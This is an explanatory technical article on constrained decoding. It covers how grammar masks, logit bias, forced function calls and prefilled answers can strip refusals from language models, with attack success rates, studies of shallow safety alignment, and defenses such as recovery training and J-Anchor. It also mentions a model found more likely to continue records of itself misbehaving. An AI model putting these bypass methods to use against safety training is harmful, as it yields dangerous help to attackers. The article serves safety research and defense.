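# Constrained decoding and model safety: how schemas, grammars, logit bias and forced tokens bypass or enforce it

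## How constrained decoding works and what an API caller can set

In constrained decoding, software limits what a language model can generate by ruling out, at every step, the continuations that would break a given rule. The rule may be a data format, the syntax of a programming language or a short list of permitted answers. Programs that read a model's output need it correctly formatted, and an unconstrained model occasionally drops a bracket or adds a sentence before the data. Companies that sell access to models (providers) therefore let the caller (the person or program that sends the request) attach such rules to it. So does the free software that runs open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

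Constrained decoding acts after the model scores the possible next tokens and before one is chosen, so a caller can use it to block a refusal without changing the model. Models trained to decline harmful requests normally do so in a plain sentence, and a rule that allows only Python code excludes that sentence. The same mechanism can also enforce a rule that training makes the model likely, but not certain, to follow, such as keeping a robot out of a closed area.

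### From scores to text

A language model writes one token, a word or a piece of one, at a time. Its vocabulary, the full list of tokens it can produce, typically has between 32,000 and 256,000 entries, according to *llg go brrr*, the technical notes for LLGuidance, an open-source engine for constrained decoding. Token boundaries do not always match those of a data format. In the notes' example of JSON, a common text format for structured data, the tokenizer of Meta's Llama models produces the single token `":"`, which closes a field's name, adds the colon and opens the field's text.

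At each step the model gives every token v in the vocabulary a logit z(v), a raw score that can be any number. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

P(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)), where the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary.

The server draws a token at random in proportion to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the result. It stops when it draws a special token that marks the end of the answer or reaches a length limit. The server can change the probabilities after the softmax and before the draw.

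### The mask

Constrained decoding changes them by means of a mask, the list of tokens allowed at the current step. Zhang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code*, define it in two parts. Let G be a grammar, a formal set of rules that defines which strings are valid outputs, and let y be the text so far. The allowed set A(y) contains every token v for which at least one continuation of "y followed by v" ends as a complete valid string of G. The server then draws from

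Q(v | y) = P(v | y) / S(y) if v is in A(y), and 0 otherwise,

where S(y) is the total probability that the model gave to the tokens in A(y). Dividing by S(y) makes the surviving probabilities add up to one again. In practice an engine sets the logits of all other tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, as Dong, Ruan and colleagues explain in *XGrammar* (2024), which preserves the proportions among the survivors: a token that was twice as likely as another stays twice as likely.

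A JSON schema is a description of the fields, types and permitted values that a JSON output must have. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) uses a very small one, an object with a single field named "value" that holds a number and nothing else. Leaving optional white space aside, the mask for that schema develops like this:

| Text so far | Tokens that pass | Examples of tokens that do not |
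|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | `{` and `{"` | `Sure`, `Sorry`, `4` |
| `{"val` | `u`, `ue`, `ue":` | `{`, `id` |
| `{"value":` | digits, a minus sign | `"`, `I`, `}` |
| `{"value":4` | more digits, a decimal point, `e`, `}` | `"`, `x` |
| `{"value":42}` | the end-of-answer token | everything else |

The mask fixes the braces and the field name. The model chooses only the number, and the mask does not ensure that the number is correct. In *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models*, Willard and Louf (2023) asked GPT-2, a small model from 2019, for Noam Chomsky's year of birth and allowed only four digits beginning with 19. The model answered 1952, which fit the required format but was wrong, since Chomsky was born in 1928.

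Suppose a model receives a harmful request and gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.97, an opening brace 0.02 and the word "Sure" 0.01. The caller can apply a mask that allows only the brace, which prevents the model from starting with the refusal. Alternatively, the caller can use a logit bias, a number added to a chosen token's logit. A bias of +5 on the brace makes it more likely but still allows the refusal.

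| Next token | No control | Mask allowing only `{` | Logit bias of +5 on `{` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal opener | 0.97 | 0 | 0.246 |
| `{` | 0.02 | 1 | 0.752 |
| "Sure" | 0.01 | 0 | 0.003 |

Under the mask, S(y) is 0.02, so the brace's probability becomes 0.02 / 0.02 = 1. The result would be the same for any nonzero original probability, even one in a billion.

Adding a bias b to a logit multiplies that token's weight by e to the power b, because the softmax takes the exponential of the logit. With b = 5 the factor is about 148, so the brace's weight rises from 0.02 to 2.97. The other two tokens still weigh 0.98 together, so the brace's probability is 2.97 / (2.97 + 0.98), or about 75%, leaving about 25% for the refusal. With b = 10 the brace's probability would be 99.8%, so a large enough bias is in practice a mask.

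### Grammars and the engines that apply them

Finding the set A(y) is slow if the server tests each of perhaps 128,000 tokens against the grammar after every token it writes. Willard and Louf avoided this with a finite-state machine, a device with a fixed list of states that moves from one to another as it reads characters. Their example uses a pattern for decimal numbers and a toy vocabulary of five tokens: "A", ".", "42", ".2" and "1". At the start, only "A" is impossible. If the model writes ".2", the number has used its decimal point, so only "42" and "1" can follow. If it writes "1", everything except "A" is still possible. The allowed tokens depend only on the current state, so the software can work them out once for each state, store them and look them up as the model writes. The lookup takes the same time on average however large the vocabulary is. Willard and Louf released the method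 in the open-source library Outlines.

A finite-state machine cannot handle nesting of unlimited depth. JSON lists can contain other lists, and every opening bracket needs its own closing bracket, so the machine must track how many are open. Its only memory is its current state, and with a fixed number of states it can track nesting only up to a certain depth. A context-free grammar can describe unlimited nesting because its rules can refer to themselves. For example, a value is a number, a string or a list, and a list is a pair of brackets with values between them. A pushdown automaton can process such a grammar. It is a finite-state machine with a stack, to which it adds an entry when a structure opens and from which it removes that entry when the structure closes. OpenAI chose context-free grammars for its service because they support this kind of nesting, and gives the example of a web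 page schema in which each element may contain child elements of the same type. Either device works for a flat schema, such as the one with a single "value" field.

The stack makes speed a problem again, because it can grow without limit and no table can list every possible stack in advance. XGrammar, an engine by Dong and colleagues, can check most tokens using only the top of the stack. For Llama 3.1 and the JSON grammar, this leaves 1,134 of about 128,000 tokens unresolved, and analyzing what may follow each rule reduces that number to 120. XGrammar stores the results for the resolved tokens in advance and checks only the rest while the model runs.

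LLGuidance, from Microsoft Research, instead arranges the vocabulary as a tree in which tokens with the same first characters share a branch. Where the grammar requires a digit, it can skip every token beginning with "a" at once. The LLGuidance project reports about 50 microseconds per mask on a benchmark of difficult JSON schemas. The CPU can compute the mask while the GPU runs the model, which leaves between 0.1 and 10 milliseconds for the work. OpenAI had adopted the engine by May 2025. Speed is no longer much of an obstacle. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) reports throughput close to that of unconstrained generation, though each grammar needs some preprocessing.

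That preprocessing compiles the schema. When OpenAI introduced schema enforcement in August 2024, its servers converted each new schema into a context-free grammar, prepared the grammar for fast lookup and cached the result. This added up to ten seconds to the first request with a typical schema and up to a minute with a complex one, but no delay to later requests with the same schema. Such a cache works poorly for AI agents, because each request may include a different selection from hundreds of tools. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong et al., 2026) therefore caches the parts that different grammars share and delays compiling some parts until generation reaches them. The paper reports compilation more than six times as fast as in earlier engines.

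XGrammar-2 can also apply a grammar to only part of an answer, letting the model write freely until it produces a certain marker, such as the opening of a tool call. One sample grammar in the LLGuidance notes leaves the model's reasoning unconstrained, then allows either a postal address in JSON or a sentence beginning with "Sorry, I can't help you", an option the grammar's author chose to include.

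### Why masking differs from asking for a valid answer

The masked output can differ from the answer the model would have given if it had happened to stick to the format, because the mask depends only on whether a valid ending exists, not on how likely the model is to reach one.

Suppose a model can open its answer in two ways. It chooses opening A with probability 0.9, but only 1% of what it would then write is valid under the grammar. It chooses opening B with probability 0.1, and everything it would then write is valid. Without masking, it would produce a valid answer starting with A with probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and one starting with B with probability 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, so A's correct share of the valid answers is 0.009 / 0.109, or about 8%. With masking, the model still picks A 90% of the time, because A can lead to a valid string, and must then continue with something from the valid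 1%.

Park and colleagues described this distortion in 2024, in work on what they called grammar-aligned decoding, and Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, set out the mathematics. The distribution one would want gives each complete string w the probability

P(w) / Σ P(w′) if w is valid, and 0 otherwise, with the sum running over all valid strings w′.

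To sample token by token from the model's own distribution over valid strings, a server would weight each candidate v by P(v | y) × c(y, v), where c(y, v) is the probability that the model, left unconstrained after writing v, finishes with a valid string. In the example, c is 0.01 for A and 1 for B. Masking in effect replaces c with 1 wherever it is above zero. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, give a case with five binary digits, where the grammar accepts 00000 and every string that starts with 1. A model with no preference among digits should produce each of these 17 strings with probability 1/17, but masking makes it produce 00000 half the time.

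Computing c exactly is infeasible because it requires summing over all possible continuations. Letting the model write freely and discarding invalid answers is an exact remedy, but it can waste nearly every sample. When Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for test files for a database program, 2 of 500 attempts satisfied the grammar. Park and colleagues' own method records each failed attempt and subtracts its probability from later draws. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) compares this to sampling without replacement and notes that it becomes very slow when there are many ways to fail, because it has to encounter each one first. According to Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues, it can need thousands of samples before it begins to converge. They proposed starting from an answer generated with masking, repeatedly rewriting it from some point onwards, and accepting or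 rejecting each rewrite according to its probability under the model.

Özgü and colleagues developed the correction that needs the least computation so far. For each grammar, they had the model write 1,000 unconstrained answers, noted which were valid, and trained a very small predictor to estimate c from the parser's current state and the candidate token. On average, this brought the output four to five times closer to the correct distribution than masking did, by a standard measure of distance between distributions, and took at most a quarter longer. Commonly used engines still apply the plain mask.

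The distortion can produce odd text. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* warns that under a complicated grammar a model may drift "out of distribution" and write long or repetitive output that obeys the syntax but makes no sense. In safety tests, a harmful answer obtained under a mask therefore does not prove that the model would have written it in ordinary use, and a useless answer may reflect the mask more than any caution the model has learned. Correcting the distortion would not restore refusals if no refusal is a valid string, because the correct distribution also gives them a probability of zero.

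### The five controls

In 2023 most of this was available only to people running their own models. Geng, Josifoski and colleagues (2023) noted in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* that services such as OpenAI's did not reveal the full probabilities needed to apply a grammar constraint. Providers now apply the constraint on their own servers, so the caller sends the rule and never sees the probabilities. Five controls matter for the cases in later sections.

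| Control | What the caller sends | What it fixes | What it leaves to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | The opening words of the model's own answer | Those words, exactly | Everything after them, including a turn to a refusal |
| Logit bias | A number for each chosen token | The odds of those tokens, in the same way at every step | The choice of each token, unless the number is extreme |
| Forced function call | The name of a function | That the answer is a call to this function | The arguments, and without strict enforcement also whether they fit the function's schema |
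| JSON schema | Fields, types and permitted values | The structure, and the wording of any field limited to a list | The content of free text fields and numbers, and the choice within a list |
| Free grammar | Rules for the whole string | The form of the output, down to single characters if the caller wishes | The choice among valid strings |

Several of these controls can produce the same result. With prefill, the server places the caller's words at the start of the answer and the model continues from there. This involves no mask, but it has the same effect as a mask that allows exactly one token at each of the first few steps. An enum, the schema entry that limits a field to a fixed list of strings, sets the field's exact text if the list has only one item. A free grammar can do almost anything a schema can.

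Logit bias applies the same adjustment at every position, whereas a mask changes with the text. OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* lists a range of -100 to 100 and describes the two extremes as a ban and an exclusive selection. A caller who gives the opening brace +100 gets a brace at the first step, where it is wanted, and at every step after that.

A caller can let the model request functions, which are pieces of the caller's own software, such as a weather lookup. The model answers with the function's name and its arguments. The caller can leave the choice to the model, require some call, or name the function, but forcing a call doesn't guarantee that the arguments match the function's schema. OpenAI guarantees a match only in "strict" mode, which runs the schema through constrained decoding; otherwise the match is a best effort. OpenAI also accepts free grammars for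 the text that a model passes to a custom tool. The caller writes them either as a regular expression, the pattern notation that a finite-state machine can follow, or in the notation of Lark, a parsing library, and LLGuidance enforces them.

Providers don't have to offer all five settings, and OpenAI cautions that support for individual settings varies by model, especially among newer reasoning models. A user who runs an open-weight model controls the loop that samples the tokens and can change any token's probability.

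### Safety training, refusals and how tests count them

Safety training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Developers show the model examples of good answers, or pairs of answers with one marked as better, or use reinforcement learning to reward safe behaviour. A refusal is an answer that declines the request, usually with a sentence such as "I cannot assist with that". Zhang and colleagues say the probability that the model refuses should be close to 1 for any malicious request.

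That goal concerns P, the model's own distribution. Under a constraint, the server samples from Q instead, and if the grammar accepts no refusal, a refusal has zero probability under Q however thorough the training was. The output then depends on how the model ranks the remaining answers, which shared 3% of the probability in the three-token example. Training that focuses on making refusals likely may have done little to rank the safer of those answers above the harmful ones.

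A jailbreak is a way of using a model that gets it to produce what its safety training should prevent. To measure how well a jailbreak works, researchers send the model a set of harmful requests and have a judge classify each answer. The attack success rate is the share of answers that the judge counts as harmful. The judge may be a person, a list of typical refusal phrases or another language model given scoring instructions.

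The figure depends a lot on what the judge counts as a success. If 100 harmful requests yield 40 refusals, 15 harmless or useless texts, 20 partial answers and 25 complete ones, a judge that counts everything except a refusal gives 60%, while one that requires a complete answer gives 25%. Zhang and colleagues count code that carries out any of the malicious requirements, partially or fully, which would give 45% here. Two studies with different judges can therefore produce very different figures for the same model and attack, so it is safer to compare constrained and unconstrained answers under one judge within a study than to compare figures across studies.

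Constrained decoding makes it even harder to choose a judge for scoring attacks. If the grammar excludes refusal phrases, a judge that searches for them will find none and will score even an empty program as a successful attack. If the schema contains a free text field, the model may refuse inside valid JSON, and a judge has to read that field to detect the refusal.

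## Prefill: writing the start of the model's answer

Prefill, in which the caller writes the opening words of the model's answer, is the simplest of the five controls. *Create a Message*, Anthropic's API reference for its Claude models, gives a harmless example. A user asks for the Greek name for the Sun and offers three options, and the caller starts Claude's reply with "The best answer is (". The natural next token is the letter of an option, so a program can read the answer without searching through an explanation.

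Callers used prefill mostly for this kind of formatting. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, a guide still online in November 2025, recommended it for producing JSON or XML, skipping introductions and keeping Claude in character during role play. Prefilling an opening brace, for example, makes Claude go straight into a JSON object. Anthropic has since removed prefill from its newer models. Users of open-weight models can still prefill answers, which is one of the easiest ways to get past those models' safety training.

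### Why the first few words matter so much

A model that declines a harmful request usually does so in its first words. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave two small chat models the 330 harmful instructions in the HEx-PHI benchmark. Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Google's Gemma-7b-1.1-IT began 96.7% with "I am unable". The researchers argued that safety training mainly changes the probabilities of these opening tokens and has little effect on how the model continues a harmful answer once it has started. They called this shallow safety alignment. Other groups had noticed similar differences between early and late tokens, but later papers on prefill generally take their explanation from this paper.

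A little arithmetic shows why a shallow change looks safe in ordinary use. The probability that a model writes a harmful answer h to a request x is

P(h | x) = P(first token of h | x) × P(rest of h | x, first token of h).

Suppose training has reduced the first factor to 0.001 but left the second at 0.6. The model then writes the harmful answer 6 times in 10,000, so a tester who only sends requests and reads the answers will find almost nothing wrong. A caller who supplies the first token replaces the first factor with 1, which raises the probability of the harmful answer to 0.6.

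Qi and colleagues first tested how much a refusal opening alone reduces harmful answers. They prefilled base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no safety training, with the start of a refusal, and GPT-4 judged the results. The Llama-2-7B base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions without a prefill and to 2.1% with the opening "I apologize, but I cannot". The same opening reduced the Gemma-7B base model's rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. Base models have learned from ordinary text that a sentence that begins as a refusal normally ends as one, so a developer could get a good safety score by training a model to produce the opening and changing little else.

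To see whether developers had in effect done this, the researchers compared each chat model with its base model along the text of harmful answers, which they had obtained from a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. At each position k they calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

D(k) = Σ P_chat(v) × log( P_chat(v) / P_base(v) ), where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary and both models are given the request and the first k − 1 tokens of the answer.

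If the two models assign the same probabilities to the next token, D is zero. If the chat model gives a refusal a 97% probability and the base model gives it 5%, with all other outcomes grouped together, D is about 2.8. For both pairs of models, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than over later ones. This measurement alone doesn't isolate the effect of safety training, because chat training also changes how a model begins harmless answers.

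In a more direct test, the researchers prefilled the start of a harmful answer and let the chat model write the rest. Llama-2-7B-Chat, which almost never complied when asked normally, produced harmful text in 42.1% of cases with five prefilled tokens and 57.0% with forty.

Qi and colleagues trace the pattern to the usual training methods. People who write example answers for a model to imitate don't write refusals that begin halfway through a harmful explanation, because nobody talks like that. Reinforcement learning scores the model on answers it generates itself. Once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening, so training rarely penalizes it for continuing from one.

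Fine-tuning, which is further training on a user's own examples, offers separate evidence. Ordinary fine-tuning on 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's share of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88.9%. Adding a penalty for changing the model's probabilities, weighted mostly toward the first five tokens, held the share to 4.6%, so protecting mainly those positions preserved most of the refusals.

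### Prefill against newer open-weight models

Researchers published the first prefill attacks on open-weight models in 2023, so developers have had time to respond. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) of the nonprofit research institute FAR.AI tested whether they had. They covered 50 models from six providers, including DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2-Thinking, GLM-4.7, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and several generations of Llama and Qwen.

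Each model received 179 requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the tests covered 23 kinds of opening, with five versions of each. A Gemma 3 model with its refusals removed wrote most of the openings. Some were agreements to help, either in general terms or repeating the request. Others imitated an internal message from the system running the model, cited invented research on the subject, or presented the answer as already under way. Still others distorted the text, for instance by reversing it or breaking it up with punctuation.

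Two guard models, separate models that check text for harmful content, judged the answers without seeing the openings. An answer counted as a success only if both rated it as strong, usable help, which is a stricter standard than the absence of a refusal. But the attacker got many tries. A kind of opening succeeded on a request if any of its five versions worked, and the broadest success figure includes every request for which any of the 115 openings worked. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers also sent each request 115 times with no prefill.

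For six recent large models, the best single kind of opening usually succeeded on between 74% of requests (GLM-4.7) and more than 90% (DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2-Thinking, the non-reasoning version of Qwen3-Next, and GPT-OSS with its reasoning left empty). With all 115 openings available, the success rate was close to 100% for nearly every model. The reasoning version of Qwen3-Next was the most resistant, at about 32% for the best single kind and 75% for all of them together. Prefill doesn't explain all of these successes, since the May 2025 update of DeepSeek-R1 produced harmful answers to 83% of the requests without any prefill, if asked often enough.

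Success rates depended on the kind of opening. Averaged over the six models, imitation system messages succeeded on 73.7% of requests, invented citations on 67.5%, agreement that named the topic on 47.1%, and general agreement such as "Sure, I can help" on only 19.6%. The simplest form of the attack therefore often fails against recent models, although the judges and requests differ too much from those of Qi and colleagues to measure the change. Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones from the same family.

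Reasoning models write a chain of thought before the final answer, and an attacker can prefill either part. When Struppek and colleagues prefilled the reasoning of the DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM and Kimi models, in a successful attack the model typically wrote the harmful material in its reasoning, often as orderly instructions, and then refused in its final answer. The study counts these cases as successes. That seems right for open-weight models, whose users can read everything the model writes, but it would overstate the harm in a product that hides the reasoning.

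GPT-OSS behaved differently. When its chain of thought was prefilled, the larger version usually went on to explain why the request was not allowed, and then refused. Even with every opening available, the attack worked on 25% of requests. When the researchers left the reasoning empty and prefilled the final answer instead, it worked on at least 99%. Much of the model's resistance to prefill evidently depended on being able to reason first. Skipping the reasoning also made the model less capable. Its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 96.2% by between 10 and 54 percentage points, depending on the opening. An opening designed to resemble the model's own reasoning lowered accuracy by only 4.8 points and still succeeded on 92.2% of the harmful requests. The newer Qwen models largely ignored an inserted marker for the end of reasoning and reasoned anyway.

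All of these judgments came from software, and nobody checked whether the harmful answers were factually correct. Most of the requests were fairly general and needed little expert reasoning. So the study is good evidence that prefill gets past refusals, but weaker evidence of how much it would help an attacker in practice.

People who download a model can also remove its refusals by editing its parameters, a procedure known as abliteration. Struppek and colleagues compared this with prefill on three models. Abliterated versions gave harmful answers to between 78.2% and 98.3% of the requests, roughly the rate an attacker achieved with all the prefilled openings. A judging model preferred the prefilled answers in 86.9% of comparisons for GPT-OSS, but preferred the abliterated versions' answers by similar margins for the two Qwen3-Next models. Prefill therefore lets a determined attacker do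 little that wasn't already possible, but it takes only a few lines of code and no changes to the model.

### Anthropic's withdrawal of the feature

Callers of hosted models can prefill only if the provider allows it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety and capability report released with the model in February, notes in a footnote that the public API no longer lets users prefill an incomplete answer, which it allowed for earlier models. By May, a footnote in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 described the feature as not generally available for Opus 4.6 "and all newer models". On models without prefill, a request that ends with a partly written answer now returns an error. The API reference still lists three models from before the change: Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (scheduled for retirement on November 30, 2026) and Claude Opus 4.5 (planned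 for retirement in January 2027).

Neither footnote gives a reason for the change, and neither does the passage on prefill in the API reference, so safety may not have been the motive. Another factor may have been that callers could by then attach a JSON schema, which made prefill less necessary for formatting. The Opus 4.6 card does show that Anthropic counts the change as a protection. Anthropic's automated tests still used partial prefill on Opus 4.6, since the technique helps draw out a model's descriptions of itself, but the scoring model was instructed that behavior seen this way "does not reflect an opportunity for real-world misuse". Many of the scores therefore leave out what the model does with a forced opening.

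The ban has one narrow exception. When a Claude model refuses partway through an answer, the API can issue a credit code that lets the caller retry on another model within five minutes. In some cases the caller may attach the text the first model wrote, and the second model continues from it, even if it normally rejects prefill. The attached text must be the first model's own, so the caller still cannot write the opening.

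Callers also keep a weaker version of the technique. The API has no memory of a conversation by default, so the caller normally sends the whole history with every request, including the model's earlier answers, which the caller can invent. Anthropic calls inserting complete, invented answers full-turn prefill, and considers it less powerful than partial-turn prefill, in which the model has to finish a sentence someone else began. After a full-turn prefill, the model starts a new answer and can open with a refusal as usual, but it has already read a history in which it appears to have cooperated.

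Anthropic introduced a rule at the end of August 2026 that restricts some of this editing. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* concerns thinking blocks, the encrypted records of Claude's reasoning that callers send back as a conversation continues. The API now returns an error if the system prompt, tools or messages before a thinking block differ from those that produced it. The rule covers all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, and accounts created since August 31 on four slightly older models.

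This limits changes to the model's earlier turns only where a thinking block follows them. A caller can choose to have the affected blocks removed, and the edited request then goes through. If a conversation never contained a thinking block, the API would seem to have nothing to check. Here Anthropic does state its motive, which is to prevent distillation rather than jailbreaks. Editing earlier turns could get Claude to reveal its encrypted reasoning, and others could distill it, meaning they could use it to train competing models without permission.

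### What the system cards report

Anthropic continues to test its models against full-turn prefill. An automated investigator inserts harmful turns written as if the tested model had produced them, and a second model scores the response. Opus 4.6 was slightly less vulnerable than Opus 4.5, but in the June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported minor regressions from Sonnet 4.6, even though Sonnet 5 did better on most alignment measures.

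Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published on June 9, reports the clearest setback. The two products use the same underlying model, and Fable 5 adds safeguards for general release. Most of the tests used Mythos 5, which Anthropic found "somewhat more vulnerable than other recent Claude models to prefill attacks". It was also more likely to continue a record that showed it misbehaving unprompted. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, saw the same tendency. Anthropic did not consider this tendency entirely new or actively dangerous.

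How much this matters depends on what callers can do. The restriction Anthropic described in May for every model since Opus 4.6 would stop ordinary users of Fable 5 from forcing an opening. The classifiers around Fable 5 add a further barrier in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Callers can still invent earlier turns. The finding may also matter when nobody is attacking. An AI agent on a long task keeps reading its own previous steps, and a model that readily continues misconduct written for it might also continue its own mistakes. The card does not establish that connection, but the possibility is a reason to keep measuring prefill susceptibility after the feature is gone.

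Withdrawing prefill protects a model only while the provider controls the server, because the ban is a check on incoming requests and doesn't change the model's parameters. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can start its answer with any tokens they like. The download doesn't include such a check, so any protection that comes with it has to be in the parameters. Struppek and colleagues add that several providers' APIs support prefill, so an open-weight model may accept it even when a company hosts it.

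### Training a model to refuse later in an answer

If safety training is too shallow, an obvious remedy is to train on positions further into the answer. Qi and colleagues built "safety recovery examples", which each contain a harmful request, the first k tokens of a harmful answer, and then a sudden refusal, often in the middle of a sentence. People are unlikely to write text like this, so ordinary training data lacks it.

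They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 such examples, mixed with harmless instructions and the model's own original answers to them. Training minimized

The loss is 0.2 × [average of −log P(refusal | request, first k tokens of harmful answer)] + 0.8 × [average of −log P(original answer | harmless instruction)].

The first part rewards the model for refusing after a bad start, and the second discourages changes to its behavior elsewhere. k was zero in half of the cases, so that the model was still trained on ordinary refusals, and a random number from 1 to 100 in the rest.

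| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill with 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefill with 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Text added to the request, optimized to provoke an agreeing answer | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Repeated sampling with altered settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The improvement extended to two attacks that involve no prefill, which supports the idea that all these attacks exploit the same weakness. On a standard comparison of helpfulness, the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. But the prefill test used straightforward openings to harmful answers, like those in the training data, and their lengths were within the range the model had seen in training. It did not include imitation system messages or invented citations, which later proved the most effective. The retrained model also remained vulnerable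 to fine-tuning on harmful examples, which anyone who has the parameters can do.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* reports a more recent attempt.

The 2026 paper compares direct preference optimization, a common way to train on pairs of better and worse answers, with a new method that presents training examples in a planned order. Across three models, the new method suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly in total. Between positions 20 and 100, where the effect of ordinary safety training has usually faded, average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0 on the paper's scale. The models also resisted prefill better, as one would expect if a forced opening only delays when they can refuse.

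### Restoring the refusal while the model runs

Other researchers study the model's internal state as it reads a forced opening, without changing its parameters. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) uses the special tokens that mark the beginning of the model's turn in a chat. When software reinserts these tokens partway through a harmful answer, the model's internal state at that point clearly distinguishes harmful content from harmless content, and the distinction gets clearer as the answer gets longer. It is much weaker at the ordinary words of the answer. A model can therefore continue a harmful text while its internal state still encodes that the text is harmful.

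Yang, Zhao and Li (2026), in *J-Anchor*, followed this process token by token and built a defense on it. They used the Jacobian lens, which translates a model's internal state at a given layer into the words that state makes more likely later on. They measured a refusal signal, based on words such as "sorry" and "cannot", and a harmfulness signal, based on words such as "illegal" and "dangerous". Both weakened over the forced opening. By its end, the refusal signal had fallen to the level seen with harmless requests, while the harmfulness signal stayed above that level. The researchers call this refusal-state erosion. It adds detail to Qi and colleagues' account, since the model's tendency to refuse appears to weaken faster than its internal representation of harm.

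J-Anchor, the defense, takes a reading just before the forced opening begins, when the model has seen only the request. It expresses both signals as z-scores, the number of standard deviations above the average for harmless text. If the reading is below a threshold, J-Anchor does nothing. Otherwise it sets a target for the refusal signal:

target = ρ × max(refusal score at the start, harmfulness score at the start), where ρ is a fixed strength setting.

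As the model processes each forced token, J-Anchor compares the current refusal score with the target and adds back the difference. With ρ set to 1, for example, starting scores of 3 for refusal and 2 for harmfulness would give a target of 3. If the refusal score had dropped to 0.5 by the tenth token, J-Anchor would push the internal state 2.5 standard deviations back toward refusal. The actual system does this separately for several components of the signal and at several layers. J-Anchor continues to monitor the refusal signal after the forced opening ends, and corrects it again if it falls below its starting level.

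Yang and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-4B, Gemma 4 E4B-IT and Qwen3-8B, with short openings and with openings several sentences long. They report that it substantially reduced successful attacks of both kinds, while answers to harmless requests and scores on mathematics problems stayed close to those of the unprotected models. The method needs no retraining or separate safety classifier.

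All four models are small, and both Qwen models ran with their reasoning turned off, so the results don't show how J-Anchor would handle an attack on a long chain of thought. The method also depends on the model detecting the danger, because a request that raises neither signal never passes the threshold. J-Anchor is software that runs alongside the model. A company hosting an open-weight model could use it to keep offering prefill at lower risk, but someone running the same model at home to obtain harmful answers can leave it out.

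## Logit bias: changing the odds of single tokens

Logit bias applies at every token the model writes, whereas prefill controls only the opening of an answer. OpenAI's help page *Using logit bias to alter token probability with the OpenAI API* presents it as a way to steer word choice. In one example, the model completes the sentence "To make soup, you'll need a", and a bias of -100 on "pot" may lead it to write "saucepan" instead. In another, a bias of +5 encourages "microwave", and the page suggests a smaller number if the model repeats the word too often.

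Logit bias can make a refusal less likely, or more likely if the provider applies it. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues also used it to extract the last layer of two OpenAI models, and both OpenAI and Google changed their APIs as a result.

### Why a token ban cannot ban a meaning

A bias of -100 effectively bans a token, but a word usually has several tokens. In the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, "online" has four, lowercase and capitalized, each with and without a leading space. OpenAI's API accepted biases on at most 300 tokens when Carlini and colleagues tested it, so at four tokens per word a caller could ban about 75 words. The model can also spell a banned word out of smaller pieces. Banning those pieces doesn't help much, because it also blocks other words that contain them.

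In 2024, a developer posting on OpenAI's forum as xiao.lu described an application that was not allowed to print "online". The developer banned the word's tokens and asked GPT-4o mini to summarize a customer's chat. The model wrote that the customer preferred an "онлайн" chat, using the Russian word for "online". With all four English tokens banned, the replacement appeared in Russian, Korean or another language, depending on the run. Instructions to answer in English didn't fix the problem, and one of them turned the whole output into Spanish. Another user in the thread banned the tokens for "Hello World" and asked GPT-4o to say the phrase. The model wrote it in lower case, and when the user banned those tokens too, it split the words into tokens differently.

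These results occur because the server adds the bias after the model has computed its logits, so the internal state that favored "online" is unchanged. The banned word's probability shifts to the next-ranked tokens, which often have nearly the same meaning. This is the intended effect for someone who wants "saucepan" instead of "pot", but a shop that bans a competitor's name can still get an assistant that recommends "the store across the street".

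### Suppressing refusals

An attacker who tries to ban refusals faces the same difficulty. Suppose a model's first token after a harmful request is "I" (on the way to "I cannot") with probability 90%, "Sorry" with 5%, "Unfortunately" with 3%, and the start of an actual answer with 2%. If the attacker bans "I" and "Sorry", the remaining probabilities are rescaled to add up to 100%. The chance of an actual answer rises from 2% to 40%, but "Unfortunately" now has a 60% chance, so the model still refuses more often than not.

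Banning more words would block more refusals, but refusals consist mostly of ordinary words, and the bans apply to the whole answer. Accurate instructions need words like "not" to tell the reader what to avoid. A model that can't use them may write something vague, wrong or incoherent, which a judge that only checks for refusal phrases would still count as a success.

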